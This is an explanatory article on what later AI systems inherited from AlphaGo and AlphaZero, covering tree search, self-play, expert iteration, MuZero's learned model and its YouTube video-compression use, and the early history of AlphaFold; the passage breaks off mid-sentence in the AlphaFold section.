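# What later AI systems inherited from game-playing self-play and search

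## What were AlphaGo and AlphaZero made of, and what counts as carrying over?

AlphaGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professional players, in a match in Seoul in March 2016. Two successors appeared in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying human games, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a single algorithm. All three combine neural networks that evaluate positions and suggest moves, a search that looks ahead from the current position, and training on games the program plays against itself.

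DeepMind later built systems for science and mathematics, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, which look for faster algorithms; and AlphaProof, which proves theorems. Over the same years, language models, networks trained to predict text, became able to work through a problem in writing before answering it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs DeepMind, connects much of this to the game programs. For the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, he wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that DeepMind had applied AlphaGo's approach to many areas of science and mathematics.

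Hassabis describes the link to the game programs differently for each system. He calls AlphaProof "the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture". He says a version of Gemini, Google's main language model, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", and that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which he does not name. For AlphaFold he makes a looser claim, that success on a search space as large as Go's had shown what AI might do for the physical sciences. Hassabis co-authored the AlphaGo and AlphaZero papers, so he is well placed to know what later systems took from them, but he was writing an anniversary post on his company's website and had good reason to give them generous credit. Testing his claim requires a list of what the game programs contained and a rule for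 deciding when a later system has inherited any of it.

### Networks, search and self-play

Go has too many possible sequences of moves for a program to search them all. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, estimate that a typical game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with 80 and 35 for chess. At those figures, the number of possible sequences has roughly 360 digits. A program can reduce the search by stopping early and estimating who is winning, or by considering only a few plausible moves at each turn. AlphaGo does both, with a neural network for each.

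A policy network takes in a position and gives each possible next move a probability. A value network takes in a position and estimates the outcome of the game. AlphaZero merges the two into one network with a separate output for each job.

Both networks improve through reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a reward that depends on the consequences, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. This is hard in a game because the reward comes late. After 150 moves, the program receives one number for a win or a loss, which doesn't show which moves were good or bad. In self-play, the program trains on games against copies of itself, so it can get as many of these results as the computers can produce.

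The search is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning procedure that builds a tree of possible continuations and visits the promising branches more often. It runs a series of simulations, each of which starts from the current board position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position once, producing a value and a set of move probabilities. The program then adds the position to the tree and updates each move on the path, adding one to its visit count and including the new value in its average. After the last simulation, the program plays the move with the most visits.

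Everything depends on how a simulation picks its way down. For each move the program stores three numbers: P, the probability from the policy network; N, the number of simulations that have already gone through the move; and Q, the average value of the positions those simulations reached. In the AlphaGo paper Silver and colleagues select the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N). Written out in full, the score is

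Q + c · P · √(parent visits) / (1 + N)

where "parent visits" counts the simulations that have passed through the position from which the move starts, and c sets the weight of exploration against results so far.

Suppose c is 1.5, the position has had 100 visits, and Q runs from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The policy network gives move A, the obvious one, a probability of 0.40, and 60 simulations of it have returned an average value of 0.52. Move B, which looks odd, has a probability of 0.02, and its single simulation returned 0.48.

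- Move A: 0.52 + 1.5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61 = about 0.62
- Move B: 0.48 + 1.5 × 0.02 × 10 / 2 = 0.63

If no other move scores higher, the next simulation goes to B, although B has the lower average and the policy network rates it twenty times less likely, because 60 visits have shrunk A's bonus below B's. After B's second visit, its bonus drops to about 0.10, and it stays ahead of A only if the new evaluation is above roughly 0.56. An unlikely move that turns out to be bad therefore takes up one or two simulations, while a good one soon gets a higher Q and more visits.

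### One turn of the AlphaZero training cycle

AlphaZero begins with random network weights, so its first move probabilities and value estimates are meaningless. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced the program, describes the following cycle.

1. The latest network plays both sides of a game. Before each move it runs 800 simulations. The program mixes random noise into the move probabilities at the root of the tree, so that moves the network would ignore still get a chance.
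2. The program turns the visit counts at the root into shares and stores them with the position. It then draws its move at random in proportion to those shares, which keeps the games varied.
3. At the end of the game the rules fix the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Every stored position receives that result as a label.
4. A separate set of processors takes batches of 4,096 stored positions and adjusts the network. The value output moves towards the actual result and the move probabilities move towards the visit shares.
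5. The updated network goes straight into the next games.

The quantity that step 4 reduces is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game and v the value that the network predicted; π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave to move a, and p(a) the probability that the network gave it. The second term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the visit shares.

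Suppose move B from the earlier example turns out to be strong, and after 800 simulations A has 480 visits, B has 240 and all other moves share 80. The training target for B is then 0.30, while the network had given it a probability of 0.02. With natural logarithms, B's part of the loss is 0.30 × 3.91, or about 1.17. If the network had given B a probability of 0.30, that part would be about 0.36. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so next time the policy network will give B, or a move like it in a similar position, a higher probability before the search begins.

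Most of AlphaZero's computation went into producing its training data. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018), the final account of the system, reports that 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI processors generated games, while only 16 of the second generation trained the networks. Chess training took about nine hours. The preprint gives 44 million chess games for that period, or about 1,360 a second.

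### Search as a teacher

A network can improve by copying a search that it guides, because the search uses more than the network's initial output for a position. It combines hundreds of evaluations of later positions, and whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game, it uses the true result instead of an estimate. Early in training, those true results are the only reliable information in the system. Later, averaging also helps. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors on individual positions tend to cancel when the search averages over a large part of the tree.

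Anthony, Tian and Barber, three researchers at University College London, independently worked out the same scheme and named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017). Search improves on the network's choices, the network learns to imitate the improved choices, and the better network then guides a better search. The paper calls the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The gap in quality between their choices limits how much the apprentice can gain in one round.

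Their experiments used Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board, here 9 cells by 9. These experiments are more informative about the mechanism than any AlphaZero match result, because they measure each half of the loop separately. First, the researchers trained a network to imitate an ordinary tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. Choosing moves with no search at all, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. When they then used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of games against the plain version. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search produced a win rate of only 56%, which is a roughly fair comparison because adding the network roughly halved the search's speed.

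The choice of training target also mattered. A network trained on the share of search visits each move received was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the move the search finally chose, although the two predicted the search's moves about equally well. (A 50-point lead in Elo, a measure of relative strength, means winning about 57% of games.) The visit shares show which moves came close to being chosen, so training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two moves that are almost equally good.

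Anthony and colleagues also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, an older method that uses no search and makes the moves from won games more likely and those from lost games less likely. Starting from the same network, expert iteration learned stronger play faster, and its results varied little between runs. Later in training, apprentices playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier rounds that used search. Hex on a small board is a modest test, and the gap between the methods could differ elsewhere. But the loop worked as the theory required, with roughly a hundred-thousandth of the computation that AlphaGo Zero used.

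The definition does not require Monte Carlo tree search. The paper also lists alpha-beta search, the classic method of chess programs, and simple greedy search as possible experts. Any procedure that reliably improves on a network's first guess could serve as the expert, so later systems could use the loop without tree search.

### From human games to the rules alone

The 2016 AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol instead learned in separate stages, which Silver and colleagues describe. They first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it with a REINFORCE-type method, in which the network played earlier versions of itself without searching. Finally, they had the improved network play itself in 30 million new games, took one position from each, and trained a value network to predict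 the winner from that position.

AlphaGo's self-play policy won more than 80% of its games against the version that had only imitated humans. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. But the human-imitation policy worked better than the self-play policy inside AlphaGo's search. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

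AlphaGo judged positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a quick game played to the end by a small, fast policy. This mixture won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two methods. The version without rollouts still outplayed every other Go program of the time, an early sign that the value network could judge positions without them.

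AlphaGo Zero removed the human games and the rollouts. It used one network, started from random play, and trained its policy on the output of its own search. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

AlphaZero removed the features of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. It predicts an expected result instead of a probability of winning, because chess and shogi allow draws. It does not use the symmetry of the Go board, which had let AlphaGo Zero turn each training position into eight. It also updates a single network continuously, whereas AlphaGo Zero adopted a new network only after it won 55% of games against the previous best. Silver and colleagues report that, with nearly all settings the same for chess, shogi and Go, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6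 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish.

The algorithm carried over from Go to chess without any knowledge of play. DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and a network trained on chess could not take a Go position as input, because its inputs describe 64 squares and the pieces on them.

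### Eight ingredients

The three programs can now be taken apart into eight ingredients, and the table shows which of them the 2016 program already had.

| Ingredient | In AlphaZero | In the AlphaGo of 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy prior | The network's move probabilities steer the search | Yes, learned from human moves |
| Value estimate | The network predicts the outcome from each new position | Yes, averaged with rollouts |
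| Search when acting | MCTS runs before every move | Yes |
| Search-made training targets | The policy learns to match the search's visit shares | No |
| Self-play | The latest network, with search, plays both sides | Yes, but after the human games and without search |
| Exact simulator | The rules give the position that follows each move | Yes |
| Automatic outcome reward | The rules give the result of each finished game | Yes |
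| No human data | Training starts from random play | No |

The two entries marked "No" are what make AlphaZero substantially different from AlphaGo. Anniversary articles tend to treat resembling AlphaGo and resembling AlphaZero as the same thing. A system that starts from human examples and then improves by reinforcement learning resembles the version of AlphaGo that played in Seoul. To resemble AlphaZero, it would have to train on the output of its own search, begin without human data, or both.

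### What the board game supplied

Silver and colleagues explain the phrase "no domain knowledge except the game rules" by listing what the rules provided. The program has the complete rules and uses them during search to work out the position after any sequence of moves, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. The rules also determine how the network receives a position and how it expresses a move, including details such as castling rights and the number of times a position has repeated. The designers matched the network's layout to the grid of the board, scaled the exploration noise to the usual number of legal moves, and cut off games that ran too long.

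Two of the eight ingredients, the simulator and the reward, therefore come from the game rather than the algorithm. A simulator here is a program that computes exactly which state follows each action. For chess, this program is short, never wrong, and fast enough to call millions of times. The reward is just as easy to compute and requires no expert grading. The network can still misjudge a position, but its evaluation does not determine who won.

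Other ingredients depend on these two. AlphaZero's kind of lookahead needs a way to determine what each move leads to. Training without human data is practical only where a program can generate its own experience and have it scored tens of millions of times. Self-play also needs a contest with two sides, and it gives the program an opponent of about its own strength at every stage. In these board games, both players can also see the whole position, nothing depends on chance, and a program can list every legal move at each turn. In the preprint's encoding, chess has 4,672 possible moves and Go has 362.

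Few problems outside games come with an exact simulator, an automatic score and an opponent. Nobody has an exact simulator for a living cell, no short program can decide whether an essay is good, and a mathematical conjecture has no opponent. DeepMind's next program, MuZero, plans with a learned model instead of an exact simulator. The model is a network trained to predict the consequences of actions. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero's play. For most later systems, the practical question is what the designers used in place of the simulator, the score and the opponent.

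### Three grades of inheritance

"Descended from AlphaGo" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for each is different. The grades apply to individual ingredients rather than whole systems, because a later program may use AlphaZero's search without using its self-play.

**Direct reuse** means that the later system runs the same algorithm. The networks may be larger and the moves may be lines of a proof instead of stones on a board, but the selection rule, or the training of a policy on visit counts, is recognisably the one described above. Evidence of direct reuse comes from a methods section, a loss function or published code. Showing that an ingredient is present doesn't show whether it contributed to the results. The best evidence for that is an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures what is lost, such as AlphaGo's comparison of its value network with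 rollouts. Where nobody has run an ablation, the next best evidence is a rival system that succeeds without the ingredient.

**Shared principle** means the same idea in another algorithm. A loop that improved a network's answers by some means other than tree search, and then trained the network on the improved answers, would share the principle of expert iteration without reusing AlphaZero. This grade is the easiest to award too freely. The idea has to be stated narrowly enough that a system could lack it, because "learns from feedback" describes most of machine learning. The game programs must also deserve the credit for it. Self-play is much older than AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues cite work by Beal and Smith, from around 2000, that used only self-play to learn the values of chess and shogi pieces from random starting values. Monte Carlo tree search was already the standard method in computer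 Go before 2016, with policies trained on human moves to guide it.

Even if two systems use identical methods, that does not prove that one inherited them from the other. AlphaGo Zero and the Hex program of Anthony and colleagues run essentially the same training loop, but neither came from the other. Evidence of inheritance has to come from citations, shared authors, or a statement by the builders about what they took and from where.

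**Inspiration only** covers cases in which people, confidence or ambition passed from one project to the next but the algorithm did not. The evidence is testimony, staff lists and dates, together with a later method that lacks the ingredients in question. Hassabis, for example, writes that he took the win in Seoul as a sign that the technology was ready for scientific problems. Such influence can be large, because a company that has just beaten a Go champion finds it easier to commit years of work to protein folding. But it is hard to test, since no one can observe what would have happened if AlphaGo had lost in 2016, and it does not show that the techniques that win at Go also work on proteins.

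The main difference between Hassabis's statements about AlphaProof and Gemini is that the first is easier to disprove. In it, he says that AlphaProof directly reuses "AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and search algorithms", which a description of the system can confirm or refute. His phrase for Gemini, "some of the techniques", could refer to either of two very different inheritances, a tree search running inside Gemini or only reinforcement learning against an automatic score.

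## What did MuZero's learned model add, and did it spread beyond games?

When MuZero's search looks beyond the current position, it relies on a learned model for everything AlphaZero's search gets from the rules of the game, including which moves are legal and when the game has ended. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped this would let the method be applied to problems that have no exact simulator, and they gave robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as examples. MuZero is therefore an obvious place to look for uses of AlphaGo's kind of lookahead outside games.

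### Three functions in place of a simulator

MuZero's network consists of three functions.

- The representation function, or encoder, takes in recent observations, such as the last 32 screens of a video game. It turns them into a hidden state, an array of numbers to which the designers assign no meaning.
- The dynamics function takes in a hidden state and a possible action. It outputs a new hidden state and a prediction of the immediate reward.
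- The prediction function takes in a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

Before each move, MuZero encodes the current position once and then searches with almost the same selection rule as AlphaZero. Each new node in the tree is a hidden state, which the dynamics function computes from the hidden state above it and the move between them. The search never constructs a chessboard. Below the root, it can follow illegal moves, because MuZero receives a list of legal moves only for the actual position at the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues could allow this because the network quickly learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past checkmate, where the network is trained to keep predicting the same value.

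MuZero's learned model replaces the simulator only inside the search. During training, MuZero plays its practice games on a real implementation of the game, which applies the rules to each move and returns the result. It still needs a reward and an environment in which it can make millions of mistakes.

### Learning only what affects the score

MuZero trains all three functions together. The training program takes a stored position, encodes it, and applies the dynamics function five times, using the moves that actually came next in the game. At the starting point and after each of the five moves, it compares the network's outputs with the record of the game. It adds up the following quantity over those six points and adjusts the network to reduce the total:

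ℓ(u, r) + ℓ(z, v) + ℓ(π, p)

Each ℓ measures the gap between a target and a prediction, and the program adds the usual small penalty on large weights. The reward the game gave is u, and the predicted reward is r. As in AlphaZero's loss, z and π are the targets for the value v and the move probabilities p. The reward term and the repeated steps through the dynamics function are new in MuZero.

In board games, the target z is the final result. An Atari game can last 30 minutes, so z instead adds the next few rewards to the search's estimate of the score after them, with each term multiplied by 0.997 for every step after the first. If the next three rewards are 0, 10 and 0, and the estimate for the rest of the game is 50, the target is 0.997 × 10 + 0.997³ × 50, or about 59.5.

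No term in MuZero's training loss compares a hidden state with a real board or screen. In Ms. Pacman, a hidden state could leave out the colour of the maze walls, which never affects the score. Two different screens could share one hidden state if the same moves and the same points follow from both. Researchers call such a model value-equivalent, meaning that from the same real situation, a sequence of actions earns the same total reward in the model as in the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), drawing on theoretical work by Grimm and colleagues, explains that a small model can be good enough for a limited set of policies and value functions even if it could never generate realistic observations.

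Value-equivalent models predate MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues trace them to the predictron, a 2017 DeepMind system, and call value prediction networks, from the same year, perhaps the closest precursor to MuZero. MuZero added a predicted policy and AlphaZero's search.

### Board games and Atari

In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero, although it used a smaller network for each evaluation. Its results on 57 Atari 2600 games were more surprising, because planning with a learned model had always done badly on this standard test. MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the previous best system, which used neither a model nor search. MuZero scored higher than R2D2 in 42 of the games.

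A version that needs less play, MuZero Reanalyze, reruns the search on old games with the latest network to produce new training targets. With 200 million frames of experience per game, its median score was 731%, against 431% for the best earlier method. At 60 frames a second, 200 million frames is about 39 days of continuous play, so even this version needed far more practice than most physical equipment could provide.

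Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that search after training helped much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept pace with a search that used the true rules, even when given ten seconds per move after training with about a tenth of a second. In Atari, scores stopped rising at around 100 simulations per move, and the policy network already played well without search. Search clearly improved the Atari results, but it seems to have done so mostly during training. On Ms. Pacman, a version of the network trained by a standard method without search learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

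### Which uses of search mattered

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind examined what planning contributes to MuZero. They used eight tasks: Go on a 9-by-9 board; Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle; the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero; Minipacman, a toy version of Pacman with changeable mazes; and the simulated control tasks Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid.

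Like AlphaZero, MuZero uses search to produce the policy network's training targets, to pick moves in the practice games, and to pick moves when the finished system plays. The team tested variants that used search for different combinations of these purposes, and scored each from 0% for an untrained network to 100% for full MuZero.

| Variant | What search deeper than one step does | Median score |
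|---|---|---|
| One-step | Nothing | 46.7% |
| Learn | Makes the training targets | 68.5% |
| Data | Picks moves in the practice games | 66.7% |
| Learn and data | Both of these | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | Both, and picks moves in the final test | 100% |

Using search only to make training targets, or only to pick moves during training, added about 20 points. Using search for both during training added about 44 points, roughly four-fifths of the gap between the one-step variant and full MuZero. Search in the final test added little on most tasks, except Acrobot and 9-by-9 Go.

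The search didn't have to be deep either. When the team limited the tree to two moves ahead and kept the number of simulations the same, performance hardly changed on most tasks, and the agent could still play Sokoban and Go reasonably well. More simulations during training generally helped, but in many of the tasks too many made performance worse.

Hamrick and colleagues tested a claim researchers often make, that a program with a model should cope better with unfamiliar situations because it can work out the consequences of its actions. They trained MuZero on 5, 10 or 100 Minipacman mazes and then gave it new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, after which scores fell sharply. Replacing the learned model with the game's exact simulator worked somewhat better, but scores levelled off far below those of a program trained on the new type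 of maze. Even the exact simulator could not make up for policy and value networks that misjudged the new mazes.

In these results, AlphaZero's use of search during training made a large difference across very different tasks, but its use of search at the moment of decision did so only in Go, the game for which DeepMind designed the method, and in one control task. Hamrick and colleagues caution that the popular test environments may not require much reasoning, even those that appear to. The ablation is good evidence about Atari and simulated robots, but weaker evidence about problems as hard as Go.

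### How accurate the learned model is

When *Nature* published MuZero's results, David Silver of DeepMind told the BBC that the system could "build its own understanding of how the world works" (*DeepMind's AI agent MuZero could turbocharge YouTube*). Later measurements support a narrower description.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained dozens of MuZero agents on the Atari game Breakout and on two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the environment gave. The predictions were nearly perfect for one or two steps. The errors grew with every further step, even for actions MuZero itself would have taken, and were larger for sequences it would rarely choose.

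Those errors limit how much search with the model can improve the policy. A better policy will often involve unfamiliar actions, for which the model is least reliable. In the two control tasks, models saved early in training were badly inaccurate when used to evaluate the stronger policies that the same agents learned later. He and colleagues also removed the policy network's guidance, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising, and replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations inside the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Breakout and the landing task, and did poorly in the pole task. It worked better in all three when they restored the policy network's guidance.

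Unlike in AlphaZero, the policy network in MuZero therefore also has to keep the search close to familiar play, where the model's predictions are accurate. He and colleagues speculate that the model's main contribution may be to give the network a richer internal representation of the situation.

Their tasks were small, and board games seem to suit MuZero better. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) added a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In 9-by-9 Go, the decoded boards matched the real game quite closely, even when the dynamics function had run from the opening position without seeing the board again. In the Atari games, the pictures stayed close to the real game for about five steps, the number used in training, and then drifted. Errors were worst for small moving objects, and the ball in Breakout sometimes disappeared. They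 found that search could compensate for many of these errors, although very large search trees still weakened play. This fits Schrittwieser and colleagues' finding that long searches helped in Go but not in Atari.

Another difficulty is that MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic. It always predicts the same result for the same state and action, while most practical problems involve some luck. A model could represent that luck by sampling one of several possible outcomes, but Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's kind of loss can train such a model incorrectly. Suppose a situation leads to a value of 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model that reproduces this coin toss exactly will fail to match the real outcome half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5. A model that always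 predicts 0.5 has an average squared error of only 0.25, so training favors the constant prediction and removes the randomness from the model.

A deterministic model should predict the average, and Voelcker and colleagues show that such a model can be enough for accurate values one step ahead, even in a random environment. They also derive a corrected loss for stochastic models, which improved results in some environments. MuZero's design is thus less restrictive than it looks, but extending it to uncertain settings takes more than making the dynamics function random.

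### Compressing video without an opponent

The best-documented use of MuZero outside games is in video compression. A program called a codec shrinks a video before it is sent over the internet. VP9, a codec that YouTube uses widely, gives each frame a number from 0 to 255, called the quantization parameter, that sets how heavily the frame is compressed. The choices depend on one another. If a clip begins with someone talking and ends with a football match, using too many bits for the conversation leaves too few for the match. The task is to choose each frame's number in turn so that the whole clip looks as good as possible without exceeding a target size.

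Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, treated each video clip as a single-player game. The game had no opponent of equal strength, which self-play provides automatically. It also had no natural definition of winning, because clips differ so much that the same picture quality can be excellent for one and poor for another.

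The researchers had the agent compete with its own record. For each clip and target size, the system keeps moving averages of the agent's picture quality and of how far it exceeds the target. A new attempt earns +1 if it beats the agent's average performance and −1 if it falls short, with staying within the target taking priority over quality. Suppose the agent's past attempts at a clip average 38.0 decibels on the standard measure of picture quality, within the size limit. An attempt at 38.2 decibels that stays within the limit earns +1, but one at 38.5 decibels that exceeds it earns −1. The averages improve as the agent does, which keeps the contest close.

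Mandhane and colleagues' method rewards the agent for beating its own past performance. This keeps a useful property of self-play, a standard that rises as the agent learns, in a problem with no second player. They distinguish the method from self-play and note that others had already proposed rewards of this kind. One drawback is that the agent has to encode every clip several times at each target size before the average of its past results is a meaningful standard.

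The rest of the system follows MuZero closely, with the same three functions and 200 simulations per decision during training. But in this first practical application, the network had to predict several measurements of the encoding as well as reward, value and policy. The team found these extra predictions crucial for learning a model good enough to search with.

On 3,062 five-second test clips, the agent needed 4.72% fewer bits on average than VP9's standard method for the same picture quality, as measured by pixel errors. A variant that was also rewarded for saving bits when it could not improve quality needed 6.28% fewer. On VMAF, a measure designed to reflect how people perceive video, the savings were only 0.53% and 1.88%. The standard method exceeded its size target on 64% of the test cases, and the basic agent on 20%.

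The finished system was tested without tree search. Because encoding has to be quick, it used the policy network's top choice for each frame. Search was used only to train the network, which is broadly consistent with the ablation by Hamrick and colleagues.

YouTube adopted the system. DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on a portion of the site's live traffic. Kahn's *Fortune* article, *YouTube video streaming now using A.I. that mastered chess and Go* (2022), quotes a DeepMind researcher as saying that the system already handled most YouTube videos, and calls this MuZero's first full-scale business application. Kahn also reports that in slideshows the agent often used bits on the transitions, where the picture changes, and left too few for the slides that people want to look at. YouTube's engineers corrected this with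 hand-written rules. Unlike a win at Go, which is exactly what the players want, a pixel-based score only approximates what viewers want, and optimising it will lead to errors where the two differ.

### Later research, world models and text

Kahn also mentions that in 2020 the US Air Force said an open-source version of MuZero had controlled the radar on a U-2 spy plane during a simulated strike. DeepMind was not involved.

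Researchers continue to extend MuZero. *OptionZero* (2025) lets it plan with learned options, which are sequences of actions that the search treats as a single step. *TransZero* (2025) uses transformers, the type of network behind language models, to expand many parts of the search tree at once. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) applies MuZero's way of learning a model to a classic problem in control theory, where researchers can prove whether it works. Other methods use MuZero's loss without its tree search. Voelcker and colleagues list TD-MPC, a family of methods for continuous control tasks such as moving simulated robots, among the methods that use a version of this loss.

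Most work on world models, which are networks that learn how an environment responds to actions, has not followed MuZero's approach. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) includes MuZero as an example built for planning. But MuZero was designed to avoid predicting the next observation, which He and colleagues describe as the prevalent approach to learning world models. Any world model that generates video takes that approach by definition.

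Predicting observations has an advantage over learning a value-equivalent model, which is tied to one reward. A model of Ms. Pacman that has learned to ignore the colour of the walls is useless if the new goal is to reach the blue wall. Someone who wants one model for many future tasks cannot train it on a single score, but can train it to predict the next frame of any recorded video. Some researchers also suggest that predicting observations may generalise better when data are scarce, because each frame contains more information than a reward. The choice seems to matter little for MuZero itself. Hamrick and colleagues found that adding observation prediction made its model slightly more accurate but left the overall pattern of their results unchanged. Like most world models, MuZero relies on planning inside a learned model, a principle that predates it.

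Language models have even less use for the dynamics function. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the next state is the old text with that token added. This rule is exact and takes almost no computation, so a search over possible texts can use it directly, as AlphaZero uses the rules of chess. The hard part is scoring the resulting text. Prediction becomes relevant again when a language model runs a program or asks a person a question, because appending a token does not reveal the program's output or the person's answer. With a program, though, the system can often run it and read the output instead of predicting it.

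The applications listed in DeepMind's undated overview, *AlphaZero and MuZero*, show the same preference for exact rules. The overview names video compression as MuZero's practical use and describes robotics and industrial systems as challenges still ahead. It credits faster algorithms for sorting, hashing and matrix multiplication to new versions of AlphaZero. AlphaTensor, which found the matrix multiplication methods, borrowed a technique from a MuZero variant, searching over a sample of the possible actions instead of all of them. But it didn't need the learned model, because ordinary arithmetic gives the exact result of every move.

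## Does AlphaFold come from the game-playing systems?

AlphaFold, the best-known system that DeepMind built after AlphaGo, learned to predict the structures of proteins mainly from structures that biologists had already measured. DeepMind first tried to solve the problem the way it had solved Go, but it gave up on that approach. Hassabis and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein structure prediction.

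### Why the Go method did not fit

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small chemical units of 20 kinds. Biologists can read their order from DNA, but the chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape takes about a year and $120,000, according to an estimate in Kahn's *Know when to fold ’em* (2020). A computer can't feasibly check every possible shape, because an average protein could take roughly 10³⁰⁰ of them, according to Hassabis in Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026).

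Kahn reports that the team's first instinct was to use deep reinforcement learning, as in Go. Folding can be turned into a game, as in Foldit, an online puzzle that caught Hassabis's attention in 2009 and gives human players points for plausible shapes. But AlphaGo had learned largely by playing against itself, and Hassabis told Kahn that self-play had no real counterpart in folding, since it "is not a two-player game".

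The score would also have been a problem. A plausible shape isn't necessarily the right one, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) notes how hard it is to model protein physics accurately with a practical amount of computation. A program trained on a flawed score would learn to exploit the flaws. Reinforcement learning is useful when a program can get a score but not the correct answer. But biologists had already measured about 140,000 structures and put them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, so DeepMind turned to supervised learning, in which a network learns to reproduce known answers. Jumper now regards the early reinforcement learning as a wrong direction, according to TBPN Digest's *AlphaFold creator John Jumper on turning a 50-year biology challenge* (2025), a summary of an interview rather than a transcript.

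### The first AlphaFold

The 2018 version of AlphaFold used a neural network for only part of the job. The system started from the sequences of related proteins in other organisms, lined up so that matching positions share a column. If two positions far apart in the sequence tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein. Other researchers had already trained networks to predict such contacts. DeepMind's network, adapted from a design for image recognition, predicted the distance between every pair of amino acids and the angles along the chain. A conventional program combined these predictions into a score for that particular protein, then bent the chain step by step to improve the score.

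This last stage is the closest any version of AlphaFold comes to searching for an answer. But it adjusted one chain by gradient descent, repeatedly making the small change that improved the score fastest, and did not compare branches. The team at first assembled structures from fragments, and *Deep Learning in Proteomics* reports that gradient descent later gave similar results.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a competition that has tested structure prediction every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, give entrants only the sequences, and compare the predictions with the measurements. In 2018, AlphaFold scored highest on 25 of the 43 hardest targets, while the next team scored highest on three. But it matched experimental quality on only about three of the 104 targets, so DeepMind's team started again.

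### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 replaced these separate parts with a single network that predicts atomic coordinates from aligned sequences. It can also use the known structures of similar proteins as templates.

The first and larger part of the network, the Evoformer, maintains two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the target protein. In each of 48 successive blocks, the network uses the sequences to update the pair entries, and the pair entries influence how it processes the sequences. The pair entries also have to be consistent with one another. If amino acid A is 4 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 9 apart. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair's entry using the other two sides of the triangles that pair belongs to.

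The second part, the structure module, turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves them into place over eight rounds. The chain doesn't have to stay connected while they move. In a process Jumper and colleagues call recycling, the program then feeds the result back into the network and runs it again, for four passes in all.

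In training, the program compares the predicted shape with the measured one from the viewpoint of each amino acid in turn. The main quantity that it reduces is the average, over all viewpoints k and atoms i, of

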